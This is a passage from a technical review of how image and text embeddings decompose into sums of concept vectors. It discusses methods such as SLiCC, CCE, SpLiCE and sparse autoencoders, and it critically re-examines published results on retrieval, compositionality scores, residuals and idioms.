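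5. Choose the sign of the direction, set any negative coefficients to zero, and move on to the next atom. After the last atom, return to step 2.

Step 5 has to choose a sign because reversing both the direction and its coefficients leaves their product unchanged. Suppose the coefficients for three images are 3, −1 and −2. Keeping the direction sets the two negative coefficients to zero, which adds 1 + 4 = 5 to the squared error. Reversing it makes the coefficients −3, 1 and 2, and setting −3 to zero adds 9. SLiCC therefore keeps the direction, even though two of the three original coefficients are negative. Li and colleagues prove that choosing the sign whose coefficients have the larger sum of squares is always better.

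The result may still not be the best atom, because another direction might fit better when the coefficients must be non-negative. Finding the best atom is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. An update can even increase the error. Rejecting such updates would keep the error from rising, but Li and colleagues accept them because they may lead to a better solution later.

An autoencoder version of the method is faster for large dictionaries. It multiplies the coefficients by the labels, so atoms of absent concepts contribute nothing. Allowing negative coefficients reduced its accuracy. Two other versions don't need image labels. One uses CLIP to guess which concepts are present, and the other learns unnamed groups and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

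CCE and SLiCC enforce largely different parts of the definition:

| Requirement | CCE | SLiCC |
|---|---|---|
| Only present concepts in the sum | Clusters take the place of labels | Enforced with labels |
| One concept per attribute | Enforced by clustering | Not enforced, as labels can occur together |
| One vector per concept | Enforced | Several atoms per label |
| Positive coefficients | Not enforced | Non-negative, with zero allowed |
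| Exact fit | Not part of the objective | Minimizes the error |

SLiCC's condition is looser than Stein and colleagues' because it allows several atoms per concept. A concept's contribution can lie anywhere in a cone instead of along one ray, so two animals' contributions can differ in direction as well as in strength. The learned atoms within a label are nearly orthogonal, whereas the centered vectors for the colors in an attribute point away from each other. This is because an object has only one color, but its embedding can combine many animal atoms.

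### Searching for images by concept

The image searches described earlier use only one concept's part of the query. Li and colleagues compared them with searches using the whole embedding and with SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues' method of decomposing CLIP embeddings into words. In its ordinary form, SpLiCE rebuilds the embedding from all the words and searches with the result. A filtered version uses only the words closest to the target concept.

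The table gives the average precision among the top 20 results for fine-grained searches (for other dogs, not just any animal) with the CLIP model ViT-L/14. The CIFAR-100 images are composites of two or three small pictures on a black canvas.

| Search vector | MIRFlickr25K | MS COCO | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 0.680 | 0.694 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| SpLiCE | 0.591 | 0.659 | 0.783 | 0.358 |
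| SpLiCE, filtered | 0.639 | 0.564 | 0.803 | 0.347 |
| SLiCC, partial | 0.829 | 0.785 | 0.863 | 0.658 |
| SLiCC, full | 0.806 | 0.739 | 0.880 | 0.721 |
| SLiCC autoencoder | 0.845 | 0.810 | 0.885 | 0.758 |

SLiCC beats both alternatives on every dataset, but the comparison with SpLiCE is uneven because SLiCC learned from thousands of labeled images of the same kind, while SpLiCE uses a general vocabulary and no image labels. When SLiCC used CLIP's predictions instead of labels, its score on MS COCO was 0.693, no better than the whole embedding, and its score on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.360. The alternating updates also matter, since the starting atoms from step 1 scored only 0.294 on MS COCO.

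Partial and full disentanglement are two ways of extracting a concept from a query. Partial disentanglement fits the query's embedding with only the target concept's atoms. Full disentanglement fits it with the atoms of every labeled concept in the image, then keeps the part contributed by the target's atoms.

Suppose "animal" has the atoms (1, 0, 0) for dogs and (0, 1, 0) for cats, and "vehicle" has one atom, (0, 0.6, 0.8). A picture of a dog in a car has the embedding (1, 0.6, 0.8), the sum of the dog and vehicle atoms. Full disentanglement recovers this sum, so the animal part is (1, 0, 0). Partial disentanglement has no vehicle atom, so it fits the embedding as 1 dog + 0.6 cat, which attributes some of the car to a cat.

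Despite such errors, partial disentanglement did better than full disentanglement on MIRFlickr25K and MS COCO, and it does not require the query's other labels. Li and colleagues suggest that similar images often share the content it wrongly includes, which helps the search. This could explain why full disentanglement did better on the CIFAR-100 composites, where the pictures next to the target are random and offer no useful context. It does not explain why full disentanglement also did better on PASCAL VOC, which consists of ordinary photos.

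In Li and colleagues' experiments with ViT-L/14, full disentanglement beat the whole embedding on every dataset, although with two smaller CLIP models it did slightly worse on fine-grained MS COCO searches. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that information exclusive to a concept is not enough to improve retrieval.

### Many dictionaries fit equally well

A small error does not show that a method has found the right concept vectors. For any invertible matrix T,

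ΛR = (ΛT)(T⁻¹R),

so the coefficients ΛT and the vectors T⁻¹R give exactly the same sums. This problem is called non-identifiability. Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out some choices of T but usually leaves many. For example, two different dictionaries reproduce these three embeddings without error:

| Embedding | Coefficients for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Coefficients for (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
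|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |

Any two vectors whose wedge contains all the data would work. More varied data can leave NMF with only one possible dictionary, up to the lengths of its vectors. If the embeddings also included (3, 0) and (0, 2), the wedge would have to reach both axes. Non-negative vectors could not go beyond the axes, so only the first dictionary would remain. Semi-NMF could still use a wider wedge.

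Sparsity helps by favoring dictionaries that need fewer coefficients, like the second one here, but these need not match human concepts. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in a sparse autoencoder's size, sparsity or starting values can produce very different dictionaries with similar errors. Labels reduce the ambiguity in SLiCC but do not remove it, because different atoms can produce the same cone for "animal".

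### Comparing learned cones with labeled concepts

Since the error cannot identify the right dictionary, Rocchi and colleagues compare learned dictionaries with concepts that have labels. Their reference is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts each concept by taking the dot product of the embedding with a weight vector. If a sparse autoencoder has found human concepts, they argue, a few of its vectors should combine with non-negative coefficients to rebuild each weight vector. They use several measures:

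- **Coverage** is the share of the weight vectors' squared length that the autoencoder's vectors can rebuild. The earlier vectors (4, 0) and (1, 1) could get no closer to (1, 2) than (1.5, 1.5), so their coverage of it is 4.5/5, or 0.9.
- **Geometric alignment** finds the most similar weight vector for each learned vector and averages these similarities, ignoring their signs.
- **Activation alignment** does the same with the coefficients across a dataset, to see whether two concepts respond to the same images.
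- **R²** measures how well a linear formula predicts all the bottleneck model's concept values from the autoencoder's coefficients.
- **F1** measures how well the 20 most active concepts in each image agree, after matching each learned concept to a labeled one.

They tested three image networks on bird photos and ImageNet. The bird concepts came from human annotators, but the 3,545 ImageNet concepts came from a vision-language model, so agreement with them is weaker evidence of agreement with people. As a check, they compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones whose vectors were random:

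| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random | F1, trained | F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.248 | 0.650 | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.092 | 0.060 |
| ViT, birds | 0.195 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 0.707 | 0.129 | 0.073 |
| DINOv2, birds | 0.139 | 0.737 | 0.860 | 0.771 | 0.124 | 0.090 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.172 | 0.868 | 0.709 | 0.318 | 0.137 | 0.038 |
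| ViT, ImageNet | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.763 | 0.204 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.868 | 0.767 | 0.267 | 0.151 | 0.048 |

Random vectors had much higher coverage in every case. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random vectors are more spread out, so their cone is larger. These dictionaries had twice as many random vectors as the space has dimensions, which gives an even chance that the cone fills the entire space. With four times as many vectors as dimensions, this is almost certain. A dictionary can therefore have high coverage simply because its cone excludes very little.

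The other measures favor the trained autoencoders, with a clear gap in R² on ImageNet. On the bird data, even random dictionaries reach an R² of 0.71 to 0.85, so a high value there is weak evidence. F1 is low throughout. The labeled concepts can often be predicted from many coefficients together, but individual learned vectors seldom correspond to them.

The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. With ResNet-50 on the birds, a standard autoencoder with a sparsity penalty had a coverage of 0.73, while TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients, had 0.25. In a larger dictionary, letting TopK use about 3.6% of the vectors at once instead of 0.12% raised coverage from 0.15 to 0.84 but lowered geometric alignment from 0.074 to 0.062.

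In Rocchi and colleagues' measurements, coverage kept rising as the dictionary grew beyond twice the size of the embedding. For ResNet-50 on the birds, it rose from 0.23 at twice the size to 0.61 at four times and 0.79 at eight times. For the ViT on ImageNet, it rose from 0.01 to 0.04 and then to 0.76. These results do not support their recommendation to use a dictionary about twice as large as the embedding, which they justify by saying that coverage levels off beyond that size.

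Using the bottleneck model's weight vectors as the reference raises another problem, because they are probes and need not match the vectors that represent the concepts. Suppose red adds (1, 0) to an embedding, a sphere adds (1, 1), and blue and cube add nothing. The probe for red is (1, −1), as in the slanted example. A dictionary of just (1, 0) and (1, 1) would describe every embedding perfectly, but the closest it can get to (1, −1) with a non-negative sum is (1, 0), for a coverage of only 0.5. Stein and colleagues compare learned vectors with averages of labeled embeddings instead. This avoids the problem when the labels are balanced, since the centered average for red then points along (1, 0).

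## How closely real embeddings fit the decomposition

Stein and colleagues also used averages of labeled embeddings as the reference in their tests on real embeddings. They measured how much of each embedding they could rebuild from the vectors for its labeled concepts, and tested whether the scores for two concepts were enough to find the inputs that have both.

### Compositionality scores on three datasets

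The tests use the same three small datasets as before: 1,001 rendered pictures from CLEVR, 261 photos from a bird collection called CUB, and 1,125 true or false statements. Each input has two labels. The image embeddings come from CLIP and the text embeddings from the language model Llama 2 13B Chat. The compositionality score is the average length of the residual, so lower is better.

| Concept vectors | Rendered objects | Birds | Statements |
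|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled averages | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 |
| K-means | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 |
| PCA | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 |
| Semi-NMF | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without the lengths of the embeddings, but the random vectors give a good estimate of those lengths. In 512 dimensions, two random vectors account for about 2/512, or 0.4%, of an embedding's squared length, so the residual is almost as long as the embedding. Concept Transformer, another method in the comparison, learned vectors that barely resemble the labeled averages. Its scores are almost identical to the random ones (4.929, 0.545 and 4.348), as one would expect if these numbers are the average lengths of the embeddings.

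Dividing the first row by the last then gives the share of the length that remains after the fit, which is about 0.64 for the rendered objects, 0.85 for the birds and 0.86 for the statements. Most of the length therefore remains unexplained in every case. R² measures fit in squared length, which makes the explained share larger. If the ratio were the same for every input, the labeled concepts would explain about 59% of the squared length for the rendered objects, 28% for the birds and 26% for the statements.

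On the rendered objects, two other image networks gave similar ratios, 0.59 for a vision transformer and 0.63 for ResNet-50.

Even a perfectly additive network would leave a large residual on bird photos, because they differ in species, pose and background, and two labels can't describe all of that. A large residual therefore doesn't prove that concepts fail to combine additively. The rendered objects probably fit better because less varies from one picture to the next.

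### Learned vectors that beat the averages

Three methods that don't use the labels score better than the labeled averages on the statements. CCE also scores slightly better on the birds, but the difference is smaller than CCE's variation between runs.

An average need not be the best vector for this score, although Stein and colleagues call the averages "ground truth". Suppose color is the only attribute and two red inputs have the embeddings (4, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean, (2, 0.5), leaves a residual of length 0.97 for each. The vector (1, 0) has a lower average residual, 0.5, because it fits the first input exactly and explains none of the second, which leaves a residual of 1. Averages are optimal for a different problem, in which the data are balanced, every coefficient is 1 and the error is squared.

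A lower score is therefore not evidence that a vector is closer to the network's real concept. On the statements, the k-means vectors fit slightly better than the labeled averages, even though their average cosine similarity with those averages is only 0.648. The gains are small, at most 1.4%, so the averages remain a reasonable reference, although other vectors can score better.

### Finding inputs that have both concepts

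For the second test, Stein and colleagues trained a linear model to detect a combination, such as "red sphere", from the scores for its two concepts. They measured success by average precision, which is 1 if all red spheres rank above all other inputs. The table shows the mean over all combinations.

| Concept vectors | Rendered objects | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
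| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| K-means | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

CCE is the best of the learned methods on the rendered objects, but PCA leads on the birds and k-means on the statements. The margins are small, and every learned method is far behind the averages on the birds. (For the averages on rendered objects, the paper's text gives 0.971 instead of 1.000, which would put PCA ahead of them.)

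Stein and colleagues use this test to argue that vectors can detect individual concepts well and still combine badly. Their example is semi-NMF on the rendered objects, which averages 0.907 on detection, measured as the chance that an input with the concept scores higher than one without it. But semi-NMF scores almost 1.00 for the three shapes and only about 0.82 for the three colors. Poor color detection is enough to explain why it has trouble finding red spheres. PCA averages 0.98 for individual concepts and also does well on combinations. These results suggest that vectors that detect individual concepts well tend to detect combinations well too.

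PCA's results also show that the two tests measure different things. PCA is second only to CCE at finding combinations of rendered objects, but its residuals there are among the largest. One possible reason is that the linear model can give a concept score a negative weight, while the compositionality score allows only non-negative coefficients.

The classification tests on larger datasets use concept scores only as inputs to a classifier, so CCE's small lead there is weak evidence that embeddings are sums of concepts. Stein and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on CCE's scores beat classifiers trained on whole embeddings by a large margin for birds and skin lesions. Each score is a dot product with a fixed vector, divided by the embedding's length, so the scores contain no information that the embedding lacks. The improvement more likely comes from the classifier being easier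 to train, although Stein and colleagues suggest that the concepts may be more relevant to the task than the raw embeddings.

### Two pictures on one canvas

Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt the embedding of a two-picture canvas from the separate pictures. For ImageNet, the weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine similarity was 0.76. Two other image collections gave nearly the same results. For joined captions, the weights were 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second. CLIP evidently gives more weight to whatever comes first, which a plain sum would not do.

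The calculation allowed negative weights. If the reported spread of 0.09 is a standard deviation, they must have been rare. But these embeddings were not centered, and CLIP's image embeddings all point in roughly similar directions, which favors positive weights.

This effect can be strong. Suppose any two unrelated pictures have a cosine similarity of s, and we fit the embedding of a third, unrelated picture as a weighted sum of the first two embeddings. The best weights are both s/(1 + s), and the rebuilt embedding has a similarity of s√2/√(1 + s) with the original. If s is 0.5, the weights are 0.33 and the similarity is 0.58. If s is 0.7, the weights are 0.41 and the similarity is 0.76, the same as for the real canvases. Repeating the check with centered embeddings, or with the wrong pictures, would show how much of the agreement comes from the pictures themselves.

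### An additive fit across vision models

Uselis and colleagues ran the broadest test of additivity in vision models, using the same model families (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO) and the same three datasets as in their measurements of angles. Before measuring the fit, they trained linear probes for the labeled concepts and kept only the part of each embedding that the probes use, which discards much of the unlabeled content. They also rescaled the space so that every direction has the same variance, because a few dominant directions could otherwise inflate the result. They then averaged the embeddings for each concept and predicted each input's embedding as the sum of its concepts' averages.

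R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the trained models and between 0.12 and 0.42 for the random baseline. The ranges overlap slightly, but every trained model beat the baseline on every dataset. The trained embeddings therefore have additive structure, but it explains only part of their variance, even after the adjustments.

The two-dimensional shapes show that some of the remainder comes from interactions, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the others. For example, changing the size of a heart may move its embedding differently from changing the size of a square. Six labeled attributes determine each picture completely: shape, color, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Each value of each attribute has its own vector, so only interactions can explain what the sum misses.

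Uselis and colleagues also tested whether more additive models generalize better. They trained probes on 10% of the combinations and measured their accuracy on unseen combinations. Models with a higher R² had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and the pattern persisted with different amounts of training data. This agrees with their theorem that ideal generalization requires additive embeddings. It does not show that additivity causes the better accuracy, since a model that represents the concepts poorly would do badly on both measures.

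### Sums in language models

Embeddings of text show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants, each labeled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular theater in Newark is labeled with genre, theater name and location. They averaged the sentence embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of labels. They then left out one combination at a time, learned one vector per concept from the rest, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts. As a control, they repeated this with shuffled labels.

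| Embeddings | Cosine similarity | With shuffled labels | True average among the five nearest | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

These similarities should be compared with the shuffled-label control. Llama has the highest similarity, but most of it remains when the labels are shuffled. In an untrained BERT model, the similarity was 0.99 with both the true and the shuffled labels. The true average was still among the five nearest 44% of the time in the untrained model, compared with 48% after two million training steps, so the retrieval figures are weaker evidence of learned concepts than they first appear. Sentences that mention the same concepts often use the same words, which could explain why the untrained model does so well.

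Guo and colleagues predict averages, so their test corresponds to the definition for combined concepts. The embeddings of individual sentences would be harder to fit.

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) added the embeddings of the two parts of compound words such as "bookstore" and compared each sum with the embedding of the whole word. The average cosine similarity was 0.85 for embedding models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for a larger one from OpenAI, all well above the similarity between random pairs of compounds. When they fitted one weight for first words and another for second words, both weights were positive in every model. They did not center the embeddings, so these positive weights have the same weakness as those in the canvas test.

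Invented compounds such as "zoodough" fit slightly better than real ones in Mistral's embeddings (0.86 against 0.85). Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture, not their training. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because a trained model can apply what it has learned about "zoo" and "dough" to a word it has never seen. Separating the effect of architecture from that of training would require a comparison with an untrained model.

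### Which tests concern positive coefficients?

Most of these studies test whether embeddings are sums, and few of them reveal anything about the signs of the coefficients.

| Test | Coefficients | Evidence about their sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality score | Chosen for each input, never negative | None, since the fit requires it |
| Detecting combinations | Chosen for each combination, either sign | None reported |
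| Two pictures on one canvas | Chosen for each canvas, either sign | Positive on average, without centering |
| Additive fit of vision models | Always 1 | None |
| Predicting left-out sentence averages | Always 1 | None |
| Compound words | One pair per model, either sign | All positive, without centering |

Stein and colleagues' score is the only one that uses non-negative coefficients, as the definition requires. Because the fit forces them to be non-negative, the score can't show how many would otherwise have been negative or how many ended up at zero. A direct test would fit centered embeddings using only the present concepts, allow coefficients of either sign, and count the negative ones.

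Stein and colleagues' detection results suggest that some embeddings would have negative scores for concepts that are present. With the labeled averages, a large bird scores higher for "large" than a bird of another size only about 85% of the time. If the other birds usually have negative scores, as centering makes likely, then some large birds probably do too. The problem seems smaller for the rendered objects, where the averages detected every combination perfectly.

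### What the residual may contain

The length of a residual doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose red and blue are at 1 and −1 on the first axis, and sphere and cube are at 1 and −1 on the second. A third coordinate of 0.3 or −0.3 could arise in two ways:

- **An unlabeled concept:** half the objects of each kind have stripes. Striped objects have 0.3 and plain ones have −0.3.
- **An interaction:** red spheres and blue cubes have 0.3, while red cubes and blue spheres have −0.3.

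If the four combinations are equally common, the third coordinate averages zero for red, blue, sphere and cube in both cases. Every residual has a length of 0.3, so the compositionality score is also the same. The cases differ when all the red spheres are averaged, because the stripes cancel out but the interaction leaves 0.3. Researchers could apply the same averaging to the bird photos to find out how much of the residual is due to missing labels.

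Missing labels account for some of it. CCE found vectors for birds in people's hands and for framed pictures of birds, neither of which the bird dataset labels. Bhalla and colleagues considerably improved SpLiCE's classification of ImageNet by adding class names such as "red-breasted merganser" to its vocabulary of common words and phrases, which could not express these species well.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute another part of the residual to variation without meaning, such as lighting or camera angle. SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings keep much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but they often have no higher cosine similarity to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from a dictionary of random vectors. This would be expected if the residual were irrelevant to the image's content. However, the line between meaningful and meaningless variation is unclear. SpLiCE's concepts for one picture included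 "macro shot", and those for another included black and white, so CLIP's vocabulary covers some properties of the photography. Text and image embeddings also remain imperfectly aligned after centering, which would enlarge the residual even if the words were right.

### Residuals of sparse autoencoders

In language models, researchers have directly studied the residuals of sparse autoencoders, which they call "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the residual from the original embedding with a linear formula. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they could predict about half of it, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

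They suggest that the predictable half includes concepts the dictionary has not learned yet. For example, if the third coordinate of the embedding represents stripes, and stripes are the only concept the dictionary lacks, copying that coordinate predicts the residual exactly. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active vectors left an unpredictable part of about the same size. New autoencoders trained on this part also fitted less well and found less interpretable concepts than those trained on the predictable part. Adding more vectors may therefore never be enough to remove the unpredictable part.

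However, the split does not separate missing concepts from interactions. The same formula would predict the third coordinate equally well if it came from an interaction between color and shape. A linear prediction shows that the residual lies in directions the dictionary represents poorly, but not what those directions mean.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that missing concepts contribute to the residual. On clinical text, autoencoders trained only on such text left a smaller residual than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable. Their vectors apparently represented medical concepts that the general dictionaries lacked.

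A small residual also would not show that the dictionary contains the true directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. The autoencoders had found other vectors whose sums approximated the data.

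### Meanings that do not compose

Stein and colleagues leave phrases like "hot dog" to future work. This phrase is a very large interaction confined to one pair of words. Vectors for "hot" and "dog" learned from other phrases would add up to the meaning "overheated animal", so the residual would have to remove that meaning and add the meaning "sausage". Positive coefficients make this harder because the sum can't subtract the animal meaning. The problem mainly affects text, since people wouldn't label a picture of a sausage "dog".

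Compound words can be used to test whether residuals are larger when a word's meaning doesn't follow from its parts. Nagar and colleagues used people's ratings of how easily each compound's meaning can be guessed from its parts. In the three newer models, compounds with higher ratings were closer to the sum of their parts, but the correlations were weak, between 0.22 and 0.28. For BERT the correlation was −0.11. Words like "Bluetooth" fit worse in the newer models, but the size of the residual is a poor guide to whether a particular word is compositional.

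Idioms give more evidence that language models process such phrases differently. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that language models interpret idioms correctly more often when the meaning is easier to infer from the words. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) found attention heads that are active for many different idioms. Processing in earlier layers also makes the words of an idiom attend to each other more strongly. A model can therefore build a meaning for the whole phrase before it produces the final embedding, and that meaning need not be a sum of the words' meanings.

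*Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) uses a model's internal embeddings to estimate how much each word contributes to an idiom. It takes the absolute value of each contribution so that positive and negative effects do not cancel. The contributions are therefore non-negative by construction, and they do not show whether a word adds to the meaning or pushes it away from its usual sense.

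A practical solution is to give the whole phrase its own concept vector, as SpLiCE's vocabulary does for some phrases. Bhalla and colleagues dropped two-word phrases whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of their two words' embeddings, since the separate words could represent those phrases well enough. A phrase like "hot dog" stays in the vocabulary if it is common and its embedding differs enough from that average. It then counts as a single concept with its own positive coefficient.
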